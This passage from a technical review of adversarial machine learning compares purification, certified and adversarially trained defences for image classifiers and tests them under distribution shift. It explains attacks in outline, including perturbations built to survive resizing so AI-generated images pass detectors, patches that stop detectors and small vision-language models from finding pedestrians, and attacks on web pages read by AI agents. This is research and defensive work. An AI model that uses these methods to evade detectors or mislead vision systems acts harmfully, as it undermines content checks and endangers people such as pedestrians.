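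Schott and colleagues went further on MNIST and dropped the separate classifier. They trained one generative model per digit and chose the digit whose model best fit the input. To change the answer from 3 to 7, a perturbation has to make the image fit the 7 model better than the 3 model, which is difficult without drawing something close to a 7. The method needs a search for every class, which means ten searches on MNIST and a thousand on ImageNet. Most of a cat photograph is also background, such as carpet or grass, and a "dog" model may fit that as well as a "cat" model does.

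### Compression and smoothing

Inputs can be cleaned without a learned model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and total variation minimisation replaces the input with a similar image in which neighbouring pixels differ less. Both rely on the crude assumption that natural images are mostly smooth.

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested the two methods on five datasets, each rescaled to three sizes, with a network trained for each size. Without a defence, the smallest MNIST images were almost always the hardest to attack. With a defence, larger images usually did better at small attack budgets. Smoothing a 14×14 digit did more harm than the attacks at every budget up to 8/255, because an image that small has no detail it can lose. At 16/255, smaller images often did better, and multi-step attacks reduced accuracy on the smoothed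 56×56 digits to well below that on the 14×14 ones.

ImageNet followed the same pattern under JPEG compression. Full-size 224×224 photographs did best at small budgets and very badly at 8/255 and 16/255. Under smoothing, they also lost accuracy fastest as the budget grew, but they still beat the smaller versions at every budget. On CIFAR-100, smoothing worked best at the original 32×32 size, where accuracy was 14 points higher than at 16×16 and 2 to 5 points higher than at 64×64 at small budgets.

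Two errors, lost detail and leftover perturbation, explain most of this. Lost detail matters more when the attack budget is small, and a large image can spare some detail. As the budget grows, leftover perturbation matters more, and a large image gives the attacker more values to change. None of the attacks that Pan and Zufelt describe takes the cleaning into account, which weakens the evidence. One of these attacks, DeepFool, makes only minimal changes, and both cleaning methods undid it almost equally well at every budget.

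An attacker who knows about this kind of cleaning can easily get past it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares the effects of different purifiers on clean images and finds that blurring and JPEG leave the images nearly unchanged. The attacker can therefore ignore the cleaning step when computing gradients and still get almost correct ones. Of the two learned compressors described earlier, only CRDR held up against such attacks.

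### Diffusion purification

Nie and colleagues cleaned images with a diffusion model that somebody had already trained to remove noise step by step, and called their method DiffPure:

1. Add random noise to the input, up to a chosen level t on a scale where 0 is the image and 1 is pure noise.
2. Run the diffusion model from level t back to 0.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noisy image in the first step is √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · noise, where a falls from 1 towards 0 as t rises. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of attacked and unattacked images become harder to tell apart as the method adds more noise. They also bounded the distance between the cleaned image and the original, and this bound grows with t. The method therefore needs enough noise to remove the attack but not so much that it destroys the object. In their CIFAR-10 tests, clean accuracy fell steadily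 as t rose, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. They chose t = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and t = 0.15 for ImageNet.

The added noise doesn't erase the adversarial perturbation, so the defence's success depends on whether the denoiser discards the perturbation or rebuilds it. With the usual noise schedule, level 0.1 adds noise of about 41/255 to each pixel value, much more than the 8/255 by which the attacker can change it. But the perturbation is one pattern spread over thousands of values, and its total strength grows with the square root of their number. Measured along the direction of that pattern, a full-budget attack on a CIFAR-10 photograph is about 10 times the standard deviation of the noise. On a 224×224 photograph it is about 23 times, even with half the budget and the higher noise level.

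Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, tested a variant called GDMP that steers the denoiser to keep its output similar to the input. Steering that preserved more detail also let more of the attack through. Without steering, the CIFAR-10 classifier had 87.7% clean accuracy and 38.4% robust accuracy. Steering towards the input's pixel values gave 90.0% and 24.1%, and steering towards its visible structure gave 93.8% and 6.9%.

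### How the ImageNet claims held up

Nie and colleagues reported 40.9% to 44.4% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, depending on the classifier. That was 3 to 8 points above the best adversarially trained networks of similar type, and clean accuracy was also higher. The method did not require retraining the classifier, and it resisted kinds of attack that defeat adversarial training.

These results depended on how the attacker's gradients were computed. An exact gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and ordinary software stores each step's intermediate results for this, which soon fills a graphics card's memory. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation backwards. The method is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate in practice. Lee and Kim replaced the many denoising steps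 with a few longer ones and computed the gradient directly. On CIFAR-10, this reduced robust accuracy from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8%.

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026) removed the approximation. Its attack stores only the images passed between steps and recomputes the rest as needed. This gives the exact gradient through the whole chain in about twice the computing time. The table shows how DiffPure has performed, with a ResNet-50 as the ImageNet classifier.

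| Tested by | Year | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 2022 | 70.6% | 40.9% |
| Lee and Kim | 2023 | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Du and colleagues | 2026 | about 42% | 22% |

*ADBM* (2024) also reports 45.8% on CIFAR-10, so three groups that used better gradients agree to within about five points. The ImageNet figure is less certain. Lee and Kim gave their attack only 20 steps there, compared with 200 on CIFAR-10, which probably explains why it did so little damage. Du and colleagues used 50 steps but tested only 100 photographs, so they measured 22%, but the true figure could be anywhere from about 15% to 31%. With a larger classifier they got 34%, compared with the 44.4% that Nie and colleagues had claimed.

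Attackers can overstate their success too. Because the cleaning is random, an image may fool the classifier in one run and fail in the next. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported cutting DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9% on CIFAR-10. Du and colleagues ran the same attack, cleaned each resulting image 50 times and averaged the predictions, which were right for 61.6% of the images.

Adversarial training is now ahead on both datasets. The best adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the RobustBench leaderboard has 35.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, and the largest networks reach 71.0%. DiffPure still lowers clean accuracy less. It scored 77% on the 100 photographs, although these were fairly easy. Combining the two defences doesn't seem to help. Nie and colleagues reported a gain, but under Lee and Kim's stronger attack, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 69.0% alone and 58.2% with a purifier in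 front of it.

Digits are not always easier for diffusion models. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Lee and Kim measured 34.3% robust accuracy for DiffPure at 8/255, well below its CIFAR-10 score, while an adversarially trained network reached 60.9%. MNIST's advantage may come more from its clean black background than from its digits.

### Whether diffusion models remove the perturbation

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, tested the projection idea by measuring how far attacked images lie from their originals before and after cleaning. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ2 distance was 1.1 before DiffPure's kind of cleaning and 3.6 after it. Cleaning also made the images less like the originals by a standard measure of visual similarity. The distance grew on ImageNet too, and for several types of attack and denoiser.

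Much of the movement is random. A cloud of slightly different versions of one image shrinks to about a quarter of its radius if the same random numbers are used each time, but more than triples in size with fresh ones. So the model suppresses small differences between inputs, as a projection would, but the place it sends them changes from run to run. Liu and Wei found that the shrinkage predicts how much real robustness a purifier adds. The randomness separately makes the attacker's task harder, because the output they are trying to control keeps changing.

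*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests how much of the defence's strength comes from unpredictability by giving the attacker the random numbers in advance. Liu and Wei put robust accuracy in that test at 16.8% on CIFAR-10. A real attacker would not know the numbers, so about 42% remains the fairer estimate of the defence's strength, but the gap suggests that more than half of that strength comes from unpredictability. Nie and colleagues' 2022 results had hinted at this, since a version without random noise in the denoising steps scored 39.9% instead of 70.6%.

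The diffusion model also has to be trained on the kind of image it cleans. Du and colleagues used a purifier trained on photographs of food to protect a CIFAR-10 classifier. Clean accuracy was still 82.8%, but robust accuracy was 7.7%, compared with 35.5% for a purifier of the same type trained on CIFAR-10. One trained on a mixture of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures scored 37.9%, so adding other images to the training data did not reduce robust accuracy.

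Newer attacks drop the limit on how much each pixel can change. DiffBreak, from 2025, makes broad, smooth changes that keep the picture looking natural and that a denoiser is unlikely to remove. According to *TARO* (2026), it cuts accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers. The same paper proposes a purifier that resists DiffBreak much better, but the evidence so far comes from its inventors.

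Limited computing power restricts both the defence and the tests of it. Nie and colleagues considered DiffPure too slow for real-time use. In *Keep It Real*, a diffusion purifier kept 69% accuracy against an attack that took its gradients from a stand-in network. An attack that computed gradients through the entire defence lowered accuracy to 28.1% on average, but it needed two high-end graphics cards for two days.

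*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests diffusion purifiers on much larger inputs, full-resolution web pages of the kind that AI agents read, which the defence cleans in tiles. The attack uses exact gradients for nearly every step, but running it for longer on 20 shop pages lowered one purifier's accuracy by another 15 points. A budget of 128/255 lets an attacker turn a whole page almost uniformly grey, yet at that budget accuracy on ten pages was still 30% for one purifier and 35% for another. Unless the agents could guess the right answer that often, the attack was still missing adversarial examples.

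## Do defences with mathematical guarantees scale any better?

Certified defences come with a proof of robustness, not just a score against the attacks researchers have tried. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with such a proof. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so no future attack can reduce it. But certified accuracy also drops between datasets of digits and datasets of photographs, and on ImageNet the proofs cover much smaller changes to the image than researchers usually test.

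### Bound propagation

Some methods can determine exactly whether an adversarial example exists near an input, but in 2019 none worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units. Faster methods are conservative, so they sometimes fail to certify an input that is robust.

The simplest of these is interval bound propagation. If an attacker can change each pixel value by up to ε, each value has a range. The method calculates the range of every unit in the first layer, feeds those ranges into the second layer, and continues to the class scores. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) states that, for one layer with weights W, the range is centred on W·x and its width grows with |W|·ε, where |W| is the absolute values of the weights. If the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than every other class's highest possible score, the prediction is certified.

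The ranges come out too wide because the method treats each unit separately. Suppose a network has two inputs, 0.6 and 0.4, and ε is 0.1. One unit adds the inputs, so its value is 1.0 and can range from 0.8 to 1.2. Another subtracts the second from the first, so its value is 0.2 and can range from 0 to 0.4. The next layer adds these two units, and the method gives the result a range of 0.8 to 1.6. But the second input cancels out, so the result is always twice the first input and can only range from 1.0 to 1.4. If the network answers "cat" for anything above 0.9, no attack can succeed, but the method can't prove this because its range goes down to 0.8.

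Each further pair of layers like these doubles the overestimate, so after ten layers the range is 32 times as wide as it should be. Trainers therefore have to fit the network to the method by minimising the loss calculated from the bounds.

Certified training works very well on handwritten digits. *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, reports that an adversarially trained MNIST network scored 93.8% under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.3, but verification software could not certify any of the first ten images, even with 1,000 seconds for each. A network trained with interval bounds had 93.8% certified accuracy and 94.3% accuracy under attack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The guarantee reduced clean accuracy by less than one point.

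Guarantees reduce accuracy much more on photographs than on simpler images. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports a CIFAR-10 network with 70.2% clean and 50.0% certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size. An adversarially trained network in the same comparison had 84.5% accuracy on clean images and 58.0% under attack. At 8/255, another group's certified network had 48.6% clean and 26.7% certified accuracy.

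*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains part of the loss in accuracy. Training on the bounds makes them nearly as tight as possible, but it restricts the network in ways that severely reduce clean accuracy. At perturbation budgets up to 0.005, these restrictions also reduce certified accuracy. Above about 0.01, the tighter bounds certify enough extra inputs to be worth the lost accuracy.

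The largest dataset in CTBENCH is TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64×64 photographs, and the budget there is only 1/255.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, the vote over many noisy copies of an input, avoids analysing the network at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that with Gaussian noise, the winning answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

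R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

σ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, p_A is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ again turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network labels 97.7% of the noisy copies "cat" and 2.3% "dog". Φ⁻¹ is then 2 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", so R is 0.25 × 4 = 1. If the split were 84% to 16%, R would be 0.5.

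With two classes, the proof is short:

1. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ.
2. Among all classifiers that label a share p_A of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most cats has a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
3. After the move, that classifier still labels a share Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ) of the cloud "cat".
4. This share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B is 1 − p_A.

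The proof assumes nothing about the network, so it holds for networks of any size. No formula based on p_A and p_B alone can give a stronger guarantee, because any larger change would fool some classifier with the same two probabilities.

In practice the defender has to estimate the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each photograph to guess the top class and 100,000 to find a lower limit for p_A, with at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. This took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on one graphics card. At that speed the full validation set would take about two months, so they certified 500 photographs. Even if every copy gets the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 copies.

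Prediction without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the model gave no answer for 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker could cause more of these close votes.

### The dimension limit

An ℓ2 certificate also covers ℓ∞ attacks, but only small ones. Changing all d pixel values by ε moves the image an ℓ2 distance of ε√d, so a certified ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For R = 1, this is about 4.6/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.66/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet radius is less than one step of brightness. The same certificate covers larger changes to fewer values, such as changing 100 values by 25 steps each.

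Certifying the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. Even if the classifier gave 100,000 noisy copies of an image the same label, the standard deviation of the noise, σ, would have to be about 1.5, which is larger than the whole range of pixel values from black to white.

Cohen and colleagues hoped that other kinds of noise would work better for other norms. Three 2020 papers largely ruled this out for ℓ∞, each under different conditions.

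*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers noise drawn independently for each pixel value from the same symmetric distribution. The proof uses a classifier that adds up all the values. The noise in this total grows as σ√d, while an attacker who changes each value by ε can shift the total by εd, so the attack succeeds once ε is somewhat larger than σ/√d. In our 97.7% example, no noise of this kind can certify more than about 2.3 times the Gaussian radius. Uniform noise is far worse, because its ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/d.

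In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allowed any noise distribution but required it to work for every possible classifier. They showed that, for a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise variance must then grow in proportion to d, the number of pixel values, on at least 99% of those values. They concluded that smoothing can do little better than certifying an ℓ2 radius and dividing it by √d.

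Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, proved the broadest result, which holds even if the defender chooses different noise for each input, provided the certificate uses only the label probabilities. The formal result is for two classes, but it also applies to existing multiclass methods because they compare only the top two classes. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) adds that estimating p_B separately, instead of setting it to 1 − p_A, doesn't help either.

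Yang and colleagues also assume that the noise must leave some difference between any two images that are far apart. They call this condition very mild, but under the ℓ∞ norm, two photographs that differ in a single pixel value can count as far apart. Noise could hide that difference without making a classifier less accurate, so the theorem may rule out some noise levels that would be harmless for photographs.

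Cohen and colleagues had noted that a 224×224 photograph can take more noise than a 56×56 version before its content disappears. Averaging each 4×4 block of the larger image cuts the noise to a quarter, so σ and R could be four times as large, which would cancel the fourfold rise in √d. Real networks get only part of this benefit. Cohen and colleagues' smoothing method certified 22% of CIFAR-10 photographs at a radius of 1 and 19% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 2. The radius roughly doubled, but it would have had to grow sevenfold to keep the same ℓ∞ guarantee. ImageNet's extra classes probably account for some of the shortfall.

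The other way round the limit is to use more information about the classifier. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) proved that a defender who probes a classifier with several kinds of noise can get as close as they like to the best possible certificate, with no loss of clean accuracy. But using more information takes more computation. Yang and colleagues describe an earlier method of this kind that takes 100 times as long as ordinary smoothing, which is already slow.

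### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

Smoothing improved quickly on ImageNet after 2019. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) added adversarial training and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a denoiser in front of an existing classifier, which avoided retraining the classifier on noisy images. Its certified accuracy was lower, at 33%, because the denoiser was not good enough.

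Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced that denoiser with a diffusion model and reached 71.1%. Their method denoises in one step, whereas the uncertified purifiers use many. Each further step adds fresh noise and can destroy information about the original picture. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that the variation from extra steps lowered clean accuracy.

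The third approach, Lipschitz networks, needs no noise. If the correct class outscores every other class by at least m, and this margin can change by at most K per unit of ℓ2 distance (its Lipschitz constant), then no change to the input smaller than m/K can alter the prediction. Computing the certificate takes a single pass through the network, and the certificate has no chance of being false.

Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit for K, but in a deep network this limit is usually far too high. In *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) redesigned the layers to allow tighter limits and called the result LiResNet. They also found that having many classes made training inefficient. The usual method pushes away only the closest wrong class, but with 200 classes, that class changed from one epoch to the next for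 over 30% of images early in training, compared with about 10% for CIFAR-10. They therefore pushed away all the wrong classes at once.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks mostly from rotations and shifts, which preserve distances exactly, and scales them to two billion parameters.

The table compares these methods on ImageNet. The clean accuracy is for the model certified at a radius of 1, and a dash means no figure is available.

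| Method | Year | Passes per certificate | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 2019 | about 100,000 | 57% | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Smoothing with adversarial training | 2019 | – | – | 56% | – | 27% | 20% |
| Smoothing with a custom denoiser | 2020 | – | 38% | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Smoothing with a diffusion model | 2022 | 10,000 | 77.1% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
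| LiResNet | 2023 | 1 | 18.8% | – | 14.2% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 1 | 41.0% | – | 22.4% | – | – |

The diffusion model helps most at small radii. At a radius of 3, an earlier smoothing method had reached 23.4%. The comparison also favours the diffusion method, because it was the only smoothing method in the table to use extra training data. On MNIST, the diffusion method does better than plain smoothing but worse than the best methods that train the classifier directly on noisy digits. At a radius of 0.75 and a noise level of 0.25, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists certified accuracies of 69.0% for plain smoothing, 90.2% for the diffusion method and 96.9% for the best of the others.

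It is also slow. Carlini and colleagues report that denoising and classifying an image takes 1.5 seconds on a high-end graphics card. If each noisy copy takes that long, certifying one photograph takes about four hours.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson object that smoothing is unsuitable for security-critical uses because it has a 0.1% chance of giving a false certificate. This is weaker than the objection about computing time, because when all the copies agree, doubling their number cuts the chance of error to one in a million without changing the radius.

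Lipschitz networks are fast enough to certify whole test sets, and LipNeXt's results allow a comparison between datasets at one radius, 36/255 (about 0.14).

| Dataset | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | 57.4% | 44.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% |

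Defences with mathematical guarantees scale about as poorly as adversarial training. Certified accuracy is 29 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, close to the gap of 27 to 30 points in the leaderboard comparisons, and accuracy on ImageNet is again close to that on CIFAR-100. So weak attacks and bad tests are not the only cause of these losses.

Larger networks still help. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making the network four times as wide raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it deeper stopped helping at about 64 layers. But an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on a full-size photograph guarantees an ℓ∞ radius, the amount by which every pixel value can change at once, of only 0.09/255.

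Certified accuracy is also well below the accuracy that the best uncertified networks keep under attack. AdvXL, the largest adversarially trained network, kept 70.4% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of size 2, while the best certified accuracy in the table at that radius is 29.5%. Some of that gap may be real robustness that nobody can yet prove, and some may exist because the attacks missed adversarial examples.

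### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate covers changes to one particular input, up to a stated size and measured in a stated way. Rotating a photograph slightly or sticking a label on an object can change the image by much more than any radius in the tables, though it would hardly confuse a person.

The certificate also guarantees only that the prediction stays the same within the certified radius, not that it is correct. A model that answers "cat" to every input has an infinite certified radius on all of them. Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which testers identify using labels. Inputs in real use have no labels, and a wrong prediction can have as large a certified radius as a correct one.

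A deployed system also computes its certificate around the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the attacker changed the image by less than R, the original would have got the same label. If the attacker changed it by more, the certificate is still valid but gives no protection, and the defender can't tell which case applies.

The proof also does not require the input to resemble the training data. A classifier with no class for X-ray scans still assigns each scan a label, and if it gives nearly all the noisy copies of a scan the same label, smoothing certifies that label with a large radius.

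## What happens when real inputs differ from the data a defence was built on?

Researchers usually measure robust accuracy on images from the same collection as the training images, using the same kind of attack as in training. A deployed system may receive different harmless inputs, such as photographs taken in fog, or face a different kind of attack. Either change usually lowers robust accuracy a lot. Other software may also process an image between the attacker and the model, as when a website shrinks and compresses every upload. The effect of this processing is harder to determine, because it can damage the attack as well as the image.

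### New photographs and new attacks

In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how new inputs and new attacks affected 706 models trained to be robust. They took 187 of the models from RobustBench and other published work and trained the rest themselves.

The new inputs covered 23 shifts from the training data. Eight are other image datasets with the same classes as CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, such as ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. The other 15 are corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The attacker then adds the same type of perturbation to these images as was used in training.

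Li and colleagues also tested the models on the original test images, using six attacks that the models had not trained on. One uses a larger perturbation budget and another uses a different norm. The other four have no ordinary norm limit. ReColor changes colours, StAdv shifts pixels slightly, and PPGD and LPA limit the change by a learned measure of how different two images look.

The table shows how many percentage points of robust accuracy the models lost on average.

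| Models trained on | New images | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ attacks | 18 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 attacks | 20 | 42 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ attacks | 27 | 22 |

The 42-point drop is partly due to stronger attacks. According to the OODRobustBench website, these models trained on ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, and the new attacks included an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255. That attack can change a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.7.

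Some of the robust accuracy lost on new images has nothing to do with attacks. The WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images has 93% clean and 71% robust accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 test set, but averages 76% and 44% on the shifted images. If the attack had fooled it on the same share of correctly classified images as on the original test set, its robust accuracy would have been 58%. So about half of the drop in robust accuracy comes from mistakes the network makes without an attack, and the other half from greater vulnerability to attack.

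Li and colleagues point out that the most robust models lose the most points on the shifted images, but these models also start with more robust accuracy to lose. A network trained with the "fast" single-step method fell only 18 points, from 43% to 25%, and kept 59% of its original robust accuracy. The WideResNet lost more points but kept 63%.

Robustness also holds up fairly well under some shifts. Random noise lowered the CIFAR-10 models' robustness by only 8 to 12 points on average, compared with 30 for fog, 32 for changes in contrast and 38 for CIFAR10-R, a set of renditions.

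### How well the original score predicts the new one

For most shifts in the images, a straight line describes the relationship between the two scores very well. For CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ attacks, the lines are roughly

robust accuracy on new collections = 0.64 × original robust accuracy − 6.3

robust accuracy on corrupted images = 0.79 × original robust accuracy − 4.2

with all scores in per cent. The lines account for 99% and 98% of the variation between models. This is useful to anyone who wants to choose a model, since a higher score on the original test set generally means a higher score elsewhere. It also counts against the idea that progress on benchmarks is worthless in practice. Ten points gained on CIFAR-10 were worth about six on new collections and eight on corrupted images.

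For fog on ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the original images came with a gain of only about one point on the foggy ones. Li and colleagues extended the linear trends between robust accuracy on original and shifted images to a model with 100% robust accuracy on the original images. The predicted average on shifted images was 66% for CIFAR-10 with ℓ∞ attacks and 43% for ImageNet. These figures are extrapolations far beyond any existing model. The CIFAR-10 figure may be too high, because scaling laws suggest that robust accuracy on the original images will level off near 90%, where the predicted average is about 59%.

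The lines are least reliable for the best models. Li and colleagues found weaker correlations for noise, fog, contrast, CIFAR10-R and ImageNet-A, and the correlations weakened further when they excluded the poorer models. One network, ranked 22nd on the original test, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and dropped to 57th overall. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023), which studied ordinary accuracy, reports that one model's lead over another may disappear when the same shift gets only slightly stronger.

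The original score predicts robustness to new attacks much less well. It still predicts robustness to a larger budget, a different norm or ReColor, but for CIFAR-10 models trained on ℓ∞ attacks, it barely predicts robustness to StAdv or LPA. A model from 2020 that ranked 70th on the original test came third overall because its robust accuracy fell only from 54% to 46% under the new attacks.

Some training methods can do better than the trend predicts. Li and colleagues found three that scored 9 to 16 points above it under new attacks without losing robustness to the original one. Extra data and better network designs also helped. Methods designed only for natural corruption did not help. CARD-Deck, the leader on RobustBench's corruption list, had 83.5% clean accuracy on shifted images and 0.5% robust accuracy.

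### Attacks that survive processing

An attacker who posts an image online doesn't control what reaches the model. The platform may resize and compress the image, and someone may post a screenshot of it. A perturbation computed for the original pixels could lose its effect on the way. An attacker who expects this can look for a perturbation that works on average over many kinds of processing:

minimise over δ the average over t of ℓ( f( t(x + δ) ), "real" )

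Here t is a randomly chosen way of processing the image, f is the model, and the loss ℓ is small when the model classifies the image as real. Attackers use the same averaging against defences with random components.

Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, used this attack on classifiers that tell AI-generated images from photographs. They took the photographs from the standard STL-10 dataset and made 1,000 synthetic images with Stable Diffusion, 100 for each of ten prompts. The attacker could change only the top or bottom 22% of the image, where meme captions often go, with a budget of 16/255. The attack included simulated resizing, compression and screenshot effects.

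The table gives their main results for a classifier built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, with the band at the bottom.

| Attack | AUROC | Accuracy | Synthetic images accepted as real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 97.0% | 5.5% |
| One perturbation shared by many images | 92.3% | 82.5% | 34.5% |
| A separate perturbation for each image | 70.5% | 88.5% | 78.0% |

The last row can't be right for a single set of images. Budhkar and colleagues describe their dataset as half real and half synthetic, so a classifier that accepts 78% of the synthetic images can be at most 61% accurate. They also give a second set of results, with confidence intervals, in which the attack lowers the AUROC only to 93.8% and 35.6% of synthetic images get through. Those figures are close to the ones for the shared perturbation. It seems safe to conclude that about a third of the synthetic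 images can get past this classifier, but the 78% figure needs confirming.

The results also don't separate the effect of processing from the effect of the attack, because Budhkar and colleagues report no score for images that are processed but not attacked, and none for an attack that ignores the processing. The results do show that ordinary resizing and compression, at least as simulated, won't reliably protect a classifier from an attacker who plans for them.

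The near-perfect score without an attack may be misleading too. STL-10 photographs are 96×96 pixels, and Budhkar and colleagues used every image at 224×224. A classifier could have learned to recognise the blur from enlarging the photographs, much as an early defence on MNIST learned to recognise a black border.

Changing the source of the images can harm a classifier as much as an attack does. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 classifiers to recognise manipulated faces and tested them on images that had not been attacked. Those trained on one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, had an average AUROC of 93.1% on new examples of that type. Across all 60 classifiers, the average was 75.3% on a mixture of manipulations and 62.6% when the real faces also came from a different dataset. Mamede and colleagues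 also describe a 2026 study by Serrano and colleagues in which adversarial training helped deepfake classifiers less reliably when the dataset changed.

### Patches on pedestrians

A printed adversarial pattern has to work when a camera sees it from various angles and in various lighting. Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, designed patches to stop a model from locating the person wearing them. They tested 11 models, none of which had a defence. Six were object detectors, which draw boxes around objects and do not detect attacks. The other five were small vision-language models, which can draw a box around whatever the user describes.

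For each model, Liang and colleagues trained one patch on 1,324 ordinary photographs of people, with random rotations of up to 20° and small changes in brightness. They then pasted it onto 331 new photographs of the same kind and 999 street scenes that the self-driving car company Waymo had recorded from its vehicles. They never printed or photographed a patch, so the results leave out most of the effects a real camera would have.

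A patch also hides part of the person, so Liang and colleagues first covered the same area with a plain grey square and counted only the images in which the model still found the person. With the patch on these images, the model could fail by drawing no box, drawing one around the patch, or drawing one somewhere else.

Moving to street scenes raised the failure rate for five models and lowered it for six. The table shows five of the eleven models and gives each figure as a share of the images counted.

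| Model | Failures, ordinary photographs | No box | Failures, Waymo | No box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s (object detector) | 78.3% | 72.8% | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| GDINO-Tiny (object detector) | 63.6% | 49.4% | 62.1% | 8.8% |
| InternVL3-2B (vision-language) | 57.7% | 56.7% | 35.4% | 4.6% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B (vision-language) | 55.2% | 53.4% | 15.4% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B (vision-language) | 20.1% | 0.0% | 39.7% | 0.0% |

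InternVL3-2B changed the most in how it failed. On ordinary photographs, nearly all of its failures were missing boxes. On Waymo scenes, it drew no box in only 4.6% of images, but in another 29.5% it drew a box on neither the person nor the patch, up from 1.0% on ordinary photographs.

How each model writes its answer explains part of this. InternVL3-2B produces a marker before it gives a box, and the patch makes that marker less likely. Without the marker, there is no box. Qwen3-VL-2B writes the coordinates as ordinary text, so the same kind of patch can move its box but never removed it in these tests. On Waymo scenes, the InternVL3-2B patch apparently no longer suppressed the marker. This isn't surprising, because a change of data can weaken an attack as well as a model, and Liang and colleagues had trained the patch on other photographs.

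InternVL3-2B's lower failure rate doesn't make it safer on the road. Without any patch, it located only 27.6% of the Waymo pedestrians, compared with over 90% of the people in ordinary photographs. The failure rate covers only the 305 images in which it could find the person behind the grey square. Oddly, that is more than the roughly 276 in which it found the person with nothing in the way. Many of its boxes must have been close to the 50% overlap with the true box that counts as correct. A small shift could then make a correct box wrong, so some of the 29.5% may reflect imprecise boxes more than a strong attack.

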